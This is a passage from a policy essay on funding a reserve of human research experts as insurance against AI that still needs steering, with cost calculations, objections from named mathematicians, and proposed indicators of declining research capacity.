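- **The field.** The choice is real in mathematics. In experimental biology, $2,000 of AI use won't prepare a single specimen.

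### Experts as insurance

Koberda and Kontorovich credit Etingof and Gerovitch with describing human mathematicians as an "intellectual reserve". A government could pay for such a reserve as it pays for insurance, hoping never to need it. The reserve is worth its yearly cost, c, if

c < p × L

where p is the chance that society will need the reserve in a given year and L is the loss that it would then prevent.

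A reserve of 1,000 researchers at $150,000 each would cost $150 million a year, about 0.3 percent of the NIH's budget. If the reserve had a 10 percent chance each year of preventing a major loss, that loss would have to exceed $1.5 billion to justify the expense. An error that led a health system to spend years on the wrong treatment could plausibly cost that much, but a misunderstood theorem rarely would.

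The result is very sensitive to p, and it is easy to use the probability over a decade by mistake instead of the annual one. If there is a 10 percent chance of needing the reserve once in a decade, p is only about 1 percent a year and L has to exceed $15 billion. L also counts only the damage the reserve would prevent. If its experts would succeed half the time, the threatened loss has to be twice as large.

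Better AI lowers p. The table assumes that if AI still needs steering, there is a 10 percent chance each year of a serious problem that needs human experts.

| Chance that AI still needs steering | Chance of needing the reserve in a year | Loss it must prevent to be worth $150 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | 5% | $3 billion |
| 20% | 2% | $7.5 billion |
| 5% | 0.5% | $30 billion |
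| 0% | 0% | No loss would be large enough |

Students who start a PhD now can help only if AI still needs correction well into the 2030s. If it will not, the government would do better to pay existing experts to stay. A government can close a reserve in any year but would need a decade or more to rebuild it, so while forecasts disagree this widely, it has reason to keep paying for somewhat longer than the formula suggests.

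The formula also assumes that the experts would disappear without the reserve. Kontorovich argues that they would not, even if AI could solve every problem without human help. He says most people prefer to learn from other people, so students will pay universities that employ human mathematicians, and those universities will do better than any that close their mathematics departments. If he is right, part of the $150 million would pay for experts who would have stayed anyway. Koberda worries that many universities could close their departments at once and take decades to notice the mistake, long enough to interrupt the passing of expertise from teacher to student. Kontorovich accepts that this could happen but considers it unlikely.

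A reserve of 1,000 people split evenly among 30 fields would have only about 33 in each. With 30-year careers, the whole reserve would need only about 33 recruits a year, too few to sustain graduate programmes in every field. Like the submarine designers, its members would also need real research to stay in practice.

### Objections

Almost everyone who proposes to protect scientists is a scientist, so readers may suspect that preserving "capacity" means protecting jobs. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) is open about this interest. It argues that the debate has dwelt on mathematicians' feelings and neglected their "concrete material interests and needs", and calls for a new agreement between mathematicians, universities, the public and industry. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but a funder can ask what the money would buy. A fellowship that requires regular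 exams without AI pays for a skill that someone has checked, while a promise to keep the current number of professors might pay their salaries without preserving their expertise.

The most serious objection is that students recruited to preserve research capacity could spend years training for work that will no longer exist. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and joined OpenAI's safety team, told Understanding AI he was confident that AI would "very shortly" become far better than people at what professional mathematicians now do. Etingof and Gerovitch reply that mathematics PhDs who leave academia have always found good jobs because they can think analytically, but that record comes from a time when employers could not buy analysis from a machine.

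Funders could reduce the unfairness by taking on more of the risk. If society wants trainees mainly as insurance, it should pay them a proper salary now, tell them plainly that the career is uncertain, and support them if they have to retrain. That would make the reserve more expensive, but it is cheap now partly because trainees bear the cost.

Some proposals would also slow discovery. The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to consider whether their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the choice may be between progress and no progress, because some proofs may be too long for anyone to understand. His example was a 10-billion-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The actual proof shrank to 76,000 lines within days, but other theorems may have no short proof. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026)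 asks whether writing papers entirely without AI is still a good use of money and effort, but defends keeping human intellectual traditions alive for later generations.

Most of the proposals, including fellowships, oral examinations and a reserve, would not delay research, but reserved projects, speed bumps and limits on AI's accuracy would slow it down. Delay does little harm in pure mathematics, but patients could die waiting for a drug. When an answer is urgent, a laboratory could let AI find it at once and then have a student reproduce the work without seeing the solution. The student would still get the practice, though probably not the excitement or the credit of a first discovery.

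### Signs that capacity is falling

PhD applications give the earliest warning of a shortage, but they say little about what scientists can do. Some other measures would be cheap to collect:

| Indicator | Warning sign | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers' estimates of their chance of staying in research, from the same people every year | Estimates fall most among those with the strongest records | Dramatic news just before the survey |
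| New PhDs' success at finding errors planted in AI-generated research | Each year's graduates find fewer errors with the same tools | Graduates who have seen the test before |
| Experts in each field who could check a major result independently, by age | Hardly any are under 45 | Experts abroad who would help |
| Share of grant money that laboratories spend on junior researchers | The share falls while total funding holds steady | Higher equipment costs |
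| Time that journals need to find a qualified reviewer | It grows faster than the number of submissions | Reviewers refusing unpaid work |

Tracking the share of grant money spent on junior researchers would help distinguish the effects of AI from those of funding cuts. If laboratories are replacing people with AI, that share should fall even when total funding does not, whereas a funding cut may leave it about the same.

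The survey of junior researchers should ask for a percentage, which would avoid the ambiguity of the mathematicians' answers at no extra cost.

Governments would also need to collect these figures more than once a year in fast-moving fields. Between March and 20 August 2026, the share of new mathematics preprints that disclosed a substantial contribution from AI rose from 1.4 to 14.1 percent, according to *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents*. An annual survey could have missed most of this change in how mathematicians work, though the percentages don't measure whether they are losing skill.

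The error-finding test is the most informative of these measures because steering research requires the ability to find errors. AI should take the test too, both alone and with an expert's help. If an expert's help no longer raised AI's score, a decline in new graduates' scores would matter much less, and the government could let the reserve shrink.
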